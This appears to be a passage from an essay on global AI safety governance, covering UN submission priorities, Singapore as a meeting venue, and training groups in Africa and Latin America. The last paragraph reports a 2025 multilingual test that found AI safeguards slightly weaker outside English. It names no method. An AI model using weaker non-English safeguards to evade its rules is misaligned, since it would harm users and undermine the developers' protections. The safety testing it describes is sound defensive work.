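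Many governments want help building AI more than they want safety rules. The United Nations collected over 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI governance in 2026. Governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. An advocate in Nairobi or Jakarta who only warns of dangers will therefore do less well than one who also offers training or access to computing power. The UN also has a scientific panel with members from many regions. In September, some of them warned against apocalyptic language, and Bengio, a co-chair, asked for a "global rational discussion" that includes the uncertainty.

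Singapore has become the most useful meeting place, partly because Chinese and American company staff can both travel there with little political trouble. Huawei, which the first NeurIPS handbook would have excluded, had an employee at the Singapore meeting. Japan and South Korea sent people from their AI safety institutes, and India sent an official from its technology ministry. India's safety institute spreads its work among universities and other partners instead of building one large laboratory.

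Smaller groups train newcomers, including the ILINA Program in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub. They can also draw on larger gatherings of machine learning researchers that people can attend without an American visa, such as the Deep Learning Indaba in Africa and Khipu in Latin America. The training groups are young and have few staff, and their members' later work will matter more than the number of people who attend.

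Researchers in other countries can already do some work that researchers in Beijing and San Francisco do badly. In 2025 government institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, tested two models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The result is modest, but developers can fix specific weaknesses, and people who speak a language are best placed to find the weaknesses in it. No contributor to the Singapore Consensus lists a Latin American institution as an employer, so Spanish and Portuguese speakers in the region must for now rely on priorities that others chose.
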